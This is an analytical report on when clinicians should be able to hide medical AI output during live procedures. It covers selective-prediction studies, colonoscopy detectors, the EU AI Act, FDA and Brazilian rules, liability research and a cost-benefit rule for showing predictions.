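Many auditors rely on the first model's confidence, which can be wrong in the same way as its prediction. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* cites evidence that modern neural networks are systematically overconfident, and notes that a rule based on confidence has the same fault. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), on models that interpret medical images and text, cites findings that these models rarely abstain when abstaining matters clinically.

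Software that hides its less confident predictions can still leave wrong ones on the screen. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model classified gastrointestinal images after a change in image resolution. It was right on 68% of all images, and on 85% of the quarter about which it was most certain. Most of that improvement came from normal images. Within the most certain quarter, the model recognised almost 99% of the normal images but only 61% of the abnormal ones. Suppression kept the easy normal cases and withheld most of the cases where a clinician might have wanted help. The predictions that remained could still label a diseased area as normal.

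Brown and colleagues warn that clinicians who learn that the software hides its doubtful output may assume that whatever it does show is correct. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but even a small one could have cancelled the rule's benefit in the knee study. The AI would have stayed visible for 7,360 readings, so one extra mistake in about every 300 of them would have offset the 25 that the rule prevented.

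An auditor can also become outdated. In the resolution test, the surest quarter of predictions were all correct on images similar to those in training, but 85% were correct after the resolution changed. A new endoscope or video processor might have a similar effect, and a change in patients can too. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) notes that developers fit these rules to data resembling the cases they expect, and that decisions shift when the share of patients with the disease changes.

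Such a shift can make the software show predictions it should withhold. Suppose half the patients at a knee clinic have a torn ligament, and the AI's output is an accurate probability. An output of 0.90 falls outside the range for withholding, so the clinician sees the prediction. At a clinic where only a fifth of patients have a tear, the same scan supports a probability of only 0.69, which is well inside that range, but the software still produces 0.90 and displays it. Unless someone checks the auditor against recent cases and retrains it, the clinician and the hospital would have little reason to notice.

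### Whether some patients get less help

If a model works less well for one group of patients, an auditor may learn to withhold its predictions for that group. Those patients would be safer from bad advice but would also get less of the good advice. Brown and colleagues tested whether suppression made decisions less fair, using a measure called the absolute average odds difference:

½ |TPR₁ − TPR₂| + ½ |FPR₁ − FPR₂|

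TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of patients with the bad outcome whom the decision-maker identifies. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of the other patients whom the decision-maker wrongly flags. The subscripts refer to the two groups, and the measure is zero when both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. If a system catches 80% of bad outcomes among white patients and 70% among other patients, with false positive rates of 20% and 16%, the measure is half of 0.10 plus half of 0.04, or 0.07. Brown and colleagues calculated it for race, age (under 50 or older) and gender, and added the three results.

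These data did not support their fears about fairness. Where the AI was better than the staff, at least one form of suppression outperformed the staff alone without being less fair. Where the staff were better, they were either fairer than at least one form of suppression or not significantly different in fairness. The uncertainty auditor was the fairest of the three in four of eight comparisons.

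This is only partly reassuring, because the measure compares errors in the final decisions and doesn't include how often predictions were missing for each group. A hospital could score well even if the software withheld predictions twice as often for older patients, as long as clinicians made up for it. Equal error rates can also result from making decisions worse for the group that had been doing better. A hospital that withholds predictions this way would do well to track how often it happens for each group, as well as the errors.

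### Choosing which help to show

Learning to defer is a related approach in which software learns whether to make a decision itself or pass it to a person. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, added a third choice, passing the case to a clinician along with the AI's advice. They tested it on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI.

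The AI alone was right for 92.0% of findings, the radiologists alone for 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI for 92.3%. Software that chose among these three options for each finding reached 97.5%. When it could choose only between the AI alone and the radiologists alone, it did no better than the AI alone. The gain therefore depended on giving radiologists the AI's advice for some findings and withholding it for others.

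Surprisingly, the software did just as well when it had only the name of the condition, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture, as when it also had the AI's output. It had apparently learned which kinds of finding suited which reader. If that holds elsewhere, a fixed list of conditions for which the AI's predictions should be withheld might replace much of what an auditor does, and clinicians could learn the list.

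The study was retrospective, though, and different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues had to pool them into one average reader. No radiologist worked with the system, so the study did not test how they would react to missing advice. The software also made the decision without a human reader in about 62% of cases, which would not help an endoscopist, who still has to steer, inspect and cut. Only the choice between showing and withholding advice would carry over to a live procedure.

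Surgical overlays might be able to withhold only part of a prediction. *DeferredSeg* (2026) describes software that outlines structures in medical images and defers to an expert on individual pixels. During an operation, an overlay could use this to hide an unclear part of an artery's outline and keep the reliable part in view, but a surgeon might mistake the gap for the end of the artery. A dotted line or a different colour would be safer, although the software would then be marking the boundary as uncertain rather than withholding it.

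### Withholding predictions during live colonoscopy

Some versions of GI Genius, which box polyps and predict whether each one is an adenoma, already withhold some predictions during live procedures. *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods* (Cherubini and Ngo Dinh, 2023), written by two employees of the manufacturer, describes how this works. One neural network classifies the polyp in each frame, and another scores the image quality. The software tracks the polyp across frames and takes a majority vote over the most recent frames. If neither "adenoma" nor "non-adenoma" wins, it displays "no prediction" beside the box. The vote continues as the camera moves, so an endoscopist can sometimes get a prediction by washing the polyp or holding the view steady.

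Cherubini and Ngo Dinh call this a design choice that lets endoscopists see how confident the AI is. They cite an experiment with recorded polyps in which endoscopists relied on the AI most when they were unsure and it appeared confident, and tended to keep their own diagnosis when they were confident and it appeared unsure. This result is more encouraging than Jabbour's, possibly because the box stays on the screen when the label is missing, so the endoscopist can still see there is a polyp to judge.

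Software withholds its predictions more often at some hospitals than at others. *Real-World Assessment of the Efficacy of Computer-Assisted Diagnosis in Colonoscopy* (Koh, Ng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 808 recorded procedures at a hospital in Singapore, where 168 of 820 outputs (20.5%) were "no prediction". Common causes were leftover stool, camera movement and too little time before removal. All 16 cancers in the study had this label, so about one in ten of the growths without a prediction was cancer. The software had been trained on adenomas, not established cancers.

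The endoscopists took samples from all 16. If they had assumed "no prediction" meant there was nothing to worry about, patients could have been seriously harmed. Cancers are usually easier to recognise than small polyps, so their caution here doesn't show that endoscopists would be as careful with less obvious growths.

*Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower rate at four Danish centres, where 83 of 772 removed polyps (10.8%) had no prediction. The software did make a prediction for the only cancer in the study, so endoscopists can't treat a missing prediction as a reliable warning of cancer either. It withheld its prediction for 28% of sessile serrated lesions without precancerous changes but for only 7% of ordinary low-grade adenomas. Endoscopists therefore got less help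 with a type of growth that is already hard to recognise.

Even with some predictions withheld, the software in Denmark misclassified 128 (19%) of the 667 polyps for which it showed a prediction, mostly by calling other growths adenomas. Lagström and colleagues did not record what the endoscopists themselves thought, and neither they nor Koh and colleagues compared the system with one that always shows a prediction. The two studies show that software can withhold predictions during a live examination, but not whether patients benefit. No trial appears to have tested a separate auditor model during live procedures.

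Withholding doubtful detection boxes would be harder than withholding doubtful labels. The endoscopist can see when GI Genius withholds a label, but when a detector withholds a box, she sees ordinary bowel wall and can't tell whether the software found nothing or found something doubtful. A message at that spot would tell her, but it would draw her eyes there just as the box would have. A message elsewhere on the screen would avoid this, but she would have to search for the doubtful area herself. Without any message, withholding boxes works much like raising the confidence threshold.

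## What do law and liability require?

An endoscopist who hides the AI's boxes and then misses a polyp may have to justify that choice to a court or an employer. Brazil's medical regulator has given doctors an explicit right to switch AI off. European Union law comes close to such a right, but the relevant articles will not apply to medical devices until 2028. American device rules leave the matter largely to manufacturers and hospitals.

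### Which devices the EU's AI Act covers, and from when

The main duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, apply to high-risk systems. According to GMP Publishing's *EU*, official guidance from 2025 classes medical AI as high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if that device needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists devices in classes IIa, IIb and III as meeting both conditions. AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* explains that current rules put software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. Polyp detectors and blood-pressure predictors should therefore count as high-risk. Software that a hospital builds for its own use generally does not, unless a notified body assesses it.

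AI inside a larger device is harder to classify. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes from the definition of a safety component AI used only for purposes like convenience or performance, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health. A feature that draws a path past the carotid artery would seem to be a safety component, even if its maker advertises it as a convenience.

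The same regulation delays the high-risk rules for medical devices until 2 August 2028, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms this date. So in December 2026, neither Article 14, on human oversight, nor Article 26, on the duties of hospitals and other users, binds anyone using a polyp detector. Devices already on the market by August 2028 come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, makers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A private clinic could therefore keep using a detector it bought in 2027 without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design did not change significantly, though the ordinary rules on medical devices would still apply.

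The rules may change again before 2028. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (December 2025) would have made most of the Act inapplicable to medical devices, but Parliament and the member states rejected that idea in May 2026, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports. The July regulation still lets the Commission limit particular duties where device law already gives equal protection. On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements for AI devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants hospitals to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, but its position is not yet law.

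### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* mainly places a duty on makers, who must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Because this duty is not a personal right, an endoscopist whose hospital had unplugged the foot pedal could not necessarily use Article 14 to have it reconnected.

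Under clause (a), the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to watch for malfunctions. This does not imply a right to hide the output and, if anything, weighs against one, because she can't notice a detector malfunctioning while its boxes are hidden. The clause does support a status label that distinguishes "off" from "fault".

Clause (b) requires only that the overseer be able to remain aware of automation bias. An endoscopist might argue that she also needs to inspect some of the bowel without boxes to guard against this bias. Awareness may not be enough, because a warning did not fully protect the clinicians in the knee experiment.

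Clause (c) requires that the clinician be able to interpret the output correctly. A maker would presumably have to explain what "no prediction" means, and that a missing box doesn't mean the bowel is normal. This clause doesn't require a way to hide the boxes either.

Clause (d) offers the best argument for a right to hide the display. The overseer must be able "to decide, in any particular situation, not to use" the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. If a particular situation can be as short as the two minutes of a polyp removal, she needs a way to stop using the AI partway through an examination. The clause lists not using the system as well as disregarding its output, and she can hardly avoid using a detector that keeps drawing her eyes to parts of the picture. This weakens the argument a maker could make that she can already disregard a box by ignoring it. The stronger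 reading is therefore that she must be able to clear a live overlay, though ignoring a risk score at the side of a monitor may be enough.

Clause (e) covers intervening in the system or interrupting it with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. For a polyp detector, the safe state is the ordinary live picture, and SKOUT's button for returning to the unprocessed picture comes close to this. For surgical navigation, a safe halt would have to keep showing the instrument's position on the scan while removing the AI's drawings. The clause doesn't mention a timed pause or require the button to be within the operator's reach, so a button on the equipment tower might comply even if the operator has to let go of the endoscope to press it.

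Makers can meet these requirements by building controls into the product or by specifying measures for the hospital to carry out. For example, a maker might supply only the tower button and instruct the hospital to have a nurse press it on request. No court or regulator appears to have decided whether this arrangement is proportionate during a delicate removal.

### What hospitals will have to do

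Article 26 requires hospitals to use a high-risk system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The authority requirement may help clinicians more than anything in Article 14, because a hospital that told its endoscopists never to turn off the detector would struggle to show that they had authority to oversee it. But hospitals can organise oversight in their own way, so a policy of starting every examination with the AI on should be acceptable.

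Hospitals must also monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the maker and the authorities. One endoscopist's annoyance at false alerts from bubbles would not normally meet that test, but repeated freezing of the live video might. Employers must tell staff and their representatives before introducing such a system. That would be a good time to decide who may turn it off.

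### How the FDA treats live-image software

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, or signals such as the arterial pressure wave. Polyp detectors, surgical overlays and blood-pressure predictors therefore count as medical devices, even if clinicians are free to ignore them.

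The FDA's 2022 guidance on this exemption also excluded software meant for time-critical decisions, on the grounds that clinicians under time pressure have little chance to weigh other information and are more prone to automation bias. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, but the statute itself excludes image analysis, so a change in guidance can't exempt a polyp detector. The concern about time pressure matters more for displays like the trauma display that Mastrianni and colleagues tested, which used spoken findings instead of images and gave clinicians only seconds to consider its advice.

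The FDA places polyp detectors in class II, its middle risk category, and requires their makers to meet special controls. Makers must test the algorithm alone and the device in clinical use, and measure how much the device degrades the picture and delays the video and the markers. They must also analyse software hazards and show in a usability assessment that the intended users can operate the device safely and correctly. The labelling must include instructions and a summary of the clinical results.

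None of these controls explicitly requires a way to hide the boxes. A maker might still need one if, for instance, the usability assessment showed that the boxes kept endoscopists from seeing where to place a snare. The FDA regulates the product, not the doctor's judgement, so an endoscopist can leave a detector off without breaking device law. That law doesn't protect her if her employer insists that she turn it on.

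### Brazil's right to switch AI off

Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine (CFM, 2026) includes in a doctor's autonomy the right not to use AI, or to switch it off, when she judges it inadequate in a given situation (Resolution 2,454, Article 19). She takes responsibility for that decision. The resolution covers systems already in use and took effect in late August 2026, 180 days after publication.

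The final decision on any medical act belongs to the doctor. Nobody may penalise her for declining to follow an AI's guidance, as long as she acts in line with technical and ethical standards. This protection would probably cover an endoscopist who ignored a box on the display after washing and inspecting the marked spot, but probably not one who ignored it because she was in a hurry.

Institutions may not impose targets or policies that subordinate doctors' conduct. A hospital that required AI in 95% of colonoscopies could breach this rule. A hospital that started the AI automatically but let doctors turn it off would be less likely to. A separate rule requires doctors to respect a patient's informed refusal of AI, so even a doctor who likes the AI's on-screen boxes needs a way to turn them off.

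The resolution combines these freedoms with heavy duties. Doctors remain fully responsible for what they do with AI and must note its use in the patient's record. They are entitled to protection from undue liability for failures attributable only to the AI, if they can show that they used it diligently and critically. In a live procedure, where the doctor is always steering or cutting, a failure will rarely be easy to attribute to the AI alone.

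It is less clear how firmly the resolution binds hospitals. *CFM regulates the use of artificial intelligence in medical applications*, by the Brazilian law firm Machado Meyer, describes the council's authority over the development and governance of AI as questionable. Regulating doctors' conduct is much closer to the council's usual work, so the right to switch off AI may be more secure than the ban on institutional targets. *Inteligência Artificial na Medicina* (2026), a guide from the Brazilian Medical Association (AMB), describes the resolution as Brazil's first dedicated solely to AI in medical practice.

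Explicit rights of this kind seem rare elsewhere. A California law in force since 2025 requires a licensed clinician, not AI alone, to decide whether care is medically necessary, but it applies to health insurers' coverage decisions. An Oregon law passed in 2025 prohibits software from using the title of nurse. Neither law gives a bedside doctor or nurse the right to turn off a display. The Brazilian right belongs to doctors, so its terms would not protect a nurse who refused to rely on an alert.

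### Following, rejecting or hiding the output

No court appears to have published a judgment on whether a clinician was negligent in following, rejecting or switching off a live AI display. The two Texas suits over the TruDi navigation system raise related claims, but a lawsuit alone does not create a legal rule. For now, courts would have to apply ordinary negligence law.

Under the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, a doctor in England is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did. An endoscopist who followed a wrong output would have to show that a competent colleague might have done the same. Removing a harmless growth because the display drew a box around it is easy to defend, but giving up a correct diagnosis of early cancer because the heatmap stayed blank is harder, since makers and guidelines tell doctors to use their own judgement.

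If the doctor rejected a correct output, the patient's lawyer can make a simple argument that the AI marked the cancer and she dismissed it. Her best defence is that nearly all new boxes are false alarms, but that defence is weaker if the box stayed on the polyp for several seconds.

The endoscopist who had the display off is in some ways better placed. Guideline panels disagree about AI in colonoscopy, so she could find respectable support for working without it. This defence is much stronger if she decided against AI before the examination than if she turned the boxes off to remove a polyp and forgot to turn them back on, because no guideline panel has endorsed leaving them off by mistake.

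The standard may also change. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which doctors can reasonably be expected to consider a validated technology, based on how established, accessible and clinically integrated it is. The term is meant for analysing cases, and no court has adopted it as a legal test. Polyp detectors are already fairly accessible, but whether they prevent cancer is unsettled. If long-term studies showed fewer cancers with AI, a doctor who left it off would need a better reason than disliking it.

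### What mock jurors decide

Two American experiments give some idea of how juries might react. In *When does physician use of AI increase liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 adults each read one of four stories about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm in every story.

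When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce the risk. This suggests that overruling the AI is not always the legally safer choice. However, doctors who rejected advice to give standard care were also departing from normal practice, so their greater risk did not come only from overruling the AI.

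*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, is closer to the case of a missed polyp. More than 1,300 adults read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions an AI had found the abnormality, in others the AI had also missed it, and in one there was no AI. In the brain-bleed case, nearly three quarters of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, compared with about half when it had missed it. With no AI, the share was in between, closer to the lower figure. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist, at least in the brain-bleed case.

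A doctor therefore seems to face more legal risk when an AI disagrees with her than when she has no AI. That gives a cautious endoscopist a reason to turn the boxes off that has nothing to do with the patient's interests. But neither experiment tested a doctor who had a working AI and chose to hide its boxes. Jurors might treat her like a doctor who never had AI, or they might blame her for turning off a safeguard, and which view they take could decide the case.

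The participants also read short stories without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. In England, judges normally decide negligence claims without a jury, so the results are less useful for predicting outcomes there.

### The argument of the UK white paper

A control that protects an endoscopist from distraction could also stop patients from benefiting from AI. In *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) say the greatest threat to the uptake of AI in healthcare is the off switch, meaning that clinicians will refuse to use tools that burden them. They attribute much of that burden to liability.

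The argument is that the clinician is likely to be liable for harm whether she accepts or rejects the AI's recommendation. If she rejects it and the patient suffers, a lawyer will ask why, and she will have to explain. If she accepts it, she may still carry all the blame, because British product liability law is hard to apply to AI. She becomes a "liability sink", absorbing blame as a heat sink absorbs heat. Fear of being blamed could push her to accept advice that she thinks is second-best but defensible, or to turn the tool off.

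Lawton and colleagues base their argument on simulated consultations in which NHS clinicians advised actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean section. Each clinician worked with three of six forms of support, which ranged from no AI to a tool that had already talked to the patient. In interviews, clinicians generally preferred the version that presented relevant facts and risks without recommending anything. When asked who would be liable for harm, several answered "Me". One clinician who disagreed with the AI said it "made me second guess myself quite a lot".

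The white paper therefore recommends that AI tools give information but no recommendations until Parliament reforms product liability. It also recommends that policymakers issue guidance on disagreements between clinicians and the AI, so that nobody treats the AI as a senior colleague to whom the clinician must defer. On this view, clinicians would be less eager to turn off the display if the tools were better and liability were fairer.

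A rule that protects doctors from awkward disagreements could deprive patients of useful advice, since only the display that included a recommendation had a clear benefit in the trauma experiment. The consultations also differed from live procedures because clinicians could discuss the choice with the patient. A polyp box is between information and advice, since it shows the endoscopist where to look but not what to do. A label such as "non-adenoma" is closer to a recommendation to leave the growth alone. If the white paper's reasoning carries over to colonoscopy, a separate switch for the labels would be more useful than one that removes everything.

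EU law is moving towards the shared liability that Lawton and colleagues want. A new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. It will not change the law in Great Britain.

### What a log of the display would prove

A dispute about a missed polyp may depend on whether the AI's detection boxes were visible when the polyp passed the camera. A lawyer could check this by comparing the log from a device such as GI Genius with the recorded video, if their clocks match.

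| What the log and video show | What a lawyer could argue | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on, polyp marked | The endoscopist had a warning and did not act on it | Endoscopist |
| Boxes on, polyp never marked | The software missed it too | Maker; endoscopist, if she relied on the boxes |
| Someone pressed the button, and the boxes stayed off | The patient lost help that was available | Endoscopist; hospital, if it gave no training or reminder |
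| The software hid the boxes or failed | Nobody chose to work without AI | Maker; hospital, if it ignored earlier faults |

A log can't show whether the endoscopist looked at a box or why she turned the boxes off. The log also can't show whether she or the nurse pressed the button, unless the system identifies the user. A short spoken or written reason, such as "off for removal", would protect her better than the logged time alone. In Brazil, such a record could also help a doctor show that she used the system diligently, which is a condition of her protection from undue liability.

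A record of the marks hidden during a pause could become damaging evidence. Years later, jurors could see a box that the software drew around a cancer but did not show the endoscopist. Bernstein's results suggest that this could turn them against her, even though the software may also have marked a dozen bubbles in the same few minutes. A fair reviewer would need all the marks from that examination, not only the correct one.

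Hospitals may not keep the logs long enough for any of this. Article 26 will require them to keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If a cancer appears two or three years after a colonoscopy, a hospital that kept its log only for the minimum period would have deleted it long before. If the detector runs in the cloud, the maker may hold the only copy. The new EU directive allows courts to order defendants to disclose relevant evidence, and to presume that a product was defective if its maker fails to comply, but a court can't recover a log that was deleted years earlier.

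Regulators may come to want these records for monitoring products rather than assigning blame. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that a UK commission on medical AI recommended a shift towards monitoring products throughout their use. If a hospital reports its detection rate without recording when the AI was visible, a regulator can't tell whether a low rate is due to the software or to the display being off.

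## When should a clinician be able to hide AI output?

A doctor in Brazil may switch AI off whenever she judges it inadequate, but that right doesn't establish when hiding the output is good for the patient. Hospitals and manufacturers could leave the choice entirely to the clinician, keep the AI on by default and allow short pauses, or make some outputs impossible to hide.

### Three positions

Full discretion for the clinician has more named supporters than any other position. In *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026), a review of AI for gallbladder surgery, Cosma, Molnar and colleagues want surgeons to remain able to hide an overlay, ask for a clean view and record their disagreement. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of emergency medical crews, concludes that crews need genuine authority over AI, and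 that the best system is sometimes one that stays in the background. Tambone and colleagues argue that a clinician can't meaningfully supervise a system unless she has the authority, time and independence to challenge it. None of these works says that she may hide any output for as long as she likes. Everyday practice comes closer to that position. A head of department told Heinlein that using the AI at all is a matter of "individual examiner judgement".

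Keeping the AI on by default and allowing only limited pauses is a possible position, though nobody writing about AI displays seems to defend it by name. The best argument for it is that clinicians often have reason to hide the output for only a minute, but it stays hidden until somebody remembers to turn it back on. Heinlein partly supports this position by suggesting that detectors be trained to recognise a polyp removal and hide their boxes temporarily. The obvious objection is that a display that keeps coming back will infuriate a clinician who has thought about the AI and decided against it. She would still need a way to disable it for the whole procedure.

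Nobody seems to have argued that clinicians should be unable to hide certain AI predictions. The case for it would rest on emergencies, where one person's irritation is a poor reason to remove a rare, urgent signal that several people in the room rely on. The two-minute limit on silencing serious ventilator alarms follows similar reasoning. But a prediction that staff can't hide would have to be right most of the time, because they could only deal with repeated false warnings by ignoring them or unplugging the system.

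### A rule for showing an output

The choice between these positions depends on what an output does for the patient. A simple rule is to show it if

qB > mH + a

Here q is the chance that the output corrects an error, B is the benefit of a correction, m is the chance that the output misleads the clinician, and H is the harm when it does. The last term, a, is the burden on the clinician's attention, measured in the same units as B and H.

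Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, developed an earlier rule of this kind for deciding when a computer should interrupt someone about a new email. They compared the value of telling the user now, rather than when she would next check her inbox, with the expected cost of the interruption. The computer can't be sure what she is doing, so it averages that cost over the possible activities, weighted by their probabilities. The cost includes covering up whatever she is looking at. Their formula has no equivalent of mH, presumably because the email has in fact arrived, whereas a polyp box can be wrong.

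In the knee experiment, the AI corrected a clinician's wrong answer in 833 of 8,000 readings of MRI scans and misled a clinician in 132, so q is about 0.104 and m about 0.0165. If the attention that predictions take up does no harm, showing every prediction helps on average unless a misleading one does more than about 6.3 times the harm that a correction prevents (833 divided by 132), which leaves a comfortable margin for most purposes.

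The average does not show the large difference between predictions. The researchers proposed withholding the AI's output on 16 of the 200 scans, where it fell in the uncertain middle of the scale. Comparing their totals with and without this change shows how many corrections and misleading events came from those scans.

| Scans | Corrections | Misleading events | Showing pays if a misleading output does less than |
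|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 833 | 132 | 6.3 times the harm a correction prevents |
| The 184 with clearer output | 806 | 77 | 10.5 times |
| The 16 with uncertain output | 27 | 55 | 0.5 times |

It is therefore better to show the AI predictions for the other scans but hide them for the 16 uncertain ones, unless misleading a clinician is only half as bad as failing to correct her. A clinician who hides the whole display to avoid the bad predictions loses far more than she gains.

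These results are sensitive to how much attention the predictions take. If a misleading prediction does as much harm as a correction prevents, the AI's net gain is 701 corrections in 8,000 readings, or about one in every 11. Showing every prediction is then worthwhile only if the attention each one takes is worth less than about 9% of a correction. The break-even ratio of harm to benefit falls from 6.3 to 3.3 if that attention is worth 5% of a correction, and to 0.25 if it is worth 10%.

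In the knee experiment, the AI cut the average reading time from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds. A box around a bubble saves an endoscopist no time. Such boxes may also become more of a burden as the examination goes on, since Hsieh and colleagues warn that repeated prompts use up vigilance. They also cite a study in which endoscopists reported no extra fatigue with the boxes on their main monitor, but the study was unblinded and its authors favoured the software.

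### What changes when the act is irreversible

An endoscopist who looks twice at a harmless fold loses a few seconds, but a surgeon who cuts the wrong duct can't undo it. If following a wrong knee prediction did ten times the harm that a correction prevented, showing every prediction would cause 0.165B of harm and prevent only 0.104B, where B is the harm prevented by one correction.

Irreversibility doesn't always count against the display, though, because an output that stops a permanent mistake also has a large B. The balance then depends on how often clinicians would go wrong without help, since AI can correct only the errors they would have made and can mislead them in all the other cases. The knee clinicians were wrong about 13% of the time on their own, so there was plenty to correct. Surgeons about to do something irreversible are usually right, so q can only be small, while m could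 be large. This is a good reason to agree with Cosma and colleagues, who recommend demanding stronger evidence the closer an output comes to an irreversible action.

The rule also assumes that a clinician who hides the output then works as if she had no AI. That assumption failed in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, where the software withheld its own predictions and clinicians missed needed treatment more often than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues add that missed treatment may be worse for these patients than unnecessary treatment, so H depends on the kind of mistake. A clinician who hides the output herself has no reason to take the blank screen as a clue, but nobody seems to have tested whether she works as well as she would without AI.

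### Can clinicians tell what they should hide?

The main problem with full discretion is that clinicians notice when the output annoys them but often can't tell when it misleads them. In interviews, the knee clinicians denied having been misled at all. If clinicians hide output because it annoys them, they may hide harmless flashes and keep wrong predictions that are steady and plausible.

The Stanford colonoscopists weren't very good at judging the benefit either. Before they learned that the AI hadn't improved detection in their trial, nine of 21 told Watkins and colleagues that it had improved their overall performance. Afterwards, 13 of 21 said the result surprised them. They did better on a more concrete question, since only two thought the detector had found a meaningful number of polyps they had missed. Some of their surprise may have been reasonable, because a single trial can miss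 a real benefit.

Clinicians may also lose patience with the AI and hide its output when it would help most. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (2025) reports a trial in which the AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 11.0% in the morning and 15.6% in the afternoon.

That trial found no difference in the number of large adenomas, and the gap between morning and afternoon could be due to chance. If the gap is real, a tired endoscopist at the end of a long list may find the boxes most irritating when her patients most need them. MDedge, a medical news outlet, also quotes Dr. Sharma on colleagues who see no need for a machine and constantly try to overrule it.

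The argument for letting clinicians hide AI output is that nobody else can see what they see. Horvitz and colleagues' software had to infer what the user was doing, whereas an endoscopist knows that she is about to close a snare. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with seven intensive-care doctors and nurses in Bristol, who stressed what they learn by standing at the end of the bed and looking at the patient. Research doesn't yet offer a better rule than that judgement. *Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasonography for Gastrointestinal Subepithelial Lesions* (Merola, Sosa-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 studies of AI for growths beneath the lining of the gut, none of which had established when an operator should disregard low-confidence AI output.

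The clinician is also responsible for the result. A senior physician told Heinlein, "You can't just say the AI made a mistake." Mastrianni and colleagues point out that if a hospital makes it hard for a clinician to disagree with an AI, it takes authority away from her but leaves her with all the responsibility.

The clinician's view of the procedure is a strong reason to let her clear the screen at once, without asking anyone. But it tells her little about how often the AI corrects or misleads people in general. Learning that takes studies of many patients, so a department that has measured those effects is better placed to choose the default. Because the clinician is responsible for the procedure, she also has a claim to turn the AI off for all of it, provided that she does so deliberately and the team knows.

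### Four cases

The settings below follow from the rule and from the evidence on each kind of display. No trial has compared them with the alternatives.

| Case | Who decides | For how long | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for polyps | The department sets the default to on; the endoscopist can pause or disable it | About a minute for a pause; one examination if she disables it | AI status |
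| Removing a polyp already found | The endoscopist, or software that recognises the tool | Until the tool leaves the picture | Clear live picture; AI status |
| Cutting near a bile duct | The surgeon | Overlay hidden except for a brief check before she cuts | Clear live picture; AI status |
| Warning of falling blood pressure | The anaesthetist | A few minutes, or until the episode she is treating ends | Measured pressure and its alarm |

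During the search, AI displays distract endoscopists fairly little relative to the number of growths they help find. False boxes diverted the gaze of Luo's endoscopists for about 14 seconds per colonoscopy, and in the pooled trials, endoscopists using AI found 0.22 more adenomas per colonoscopy. That is about one extra adenoma for each minute of diverted gaze. Finding one additional patient with an advanced growth takes about 19 minutes of diverted gaze, spread over more than 80 patients.

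This calculation favours leaving the boxes on, but only if the gain is real in the department concerned. If a large local audit found no gain, even 14 seconds would be too much, and an endoscopist would have a good case for disabling the detector. A missing box can also mislead. A resident told Heinlein that young colleagues "just stare into the centre" and expect a box to appear if there is anything to find. Someone with that habit might search better with the AI off, as long as she knows it is off.

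Once the endoscopist has decided to remove a polyp, the box around it has nothing left to correct. At that point q is almost zero and a is at its highest, so hiding the box is clearly right. The only real risk is missing a second polyp nearby, and she can look for one when the boxes return. If the software also predicts the polyp's type, she may want to see that label until she has decided whether to remove the polyp, but not afterwards.

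### Cutting near a bile duct

In keyhole removal of the gallbladder, the surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, which connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct. Surgeons fear cutting the main duct by mistake. Cosma and colleagues cite an analysis of 252 such injuries, 97% of which were caused mainly by a visual illusion. The surgeon usually had the skill to cut in the right place but mistook the main duct for the cystic duct. The best argument for showing an overlay that labels the ducts is that it addresses this problem.

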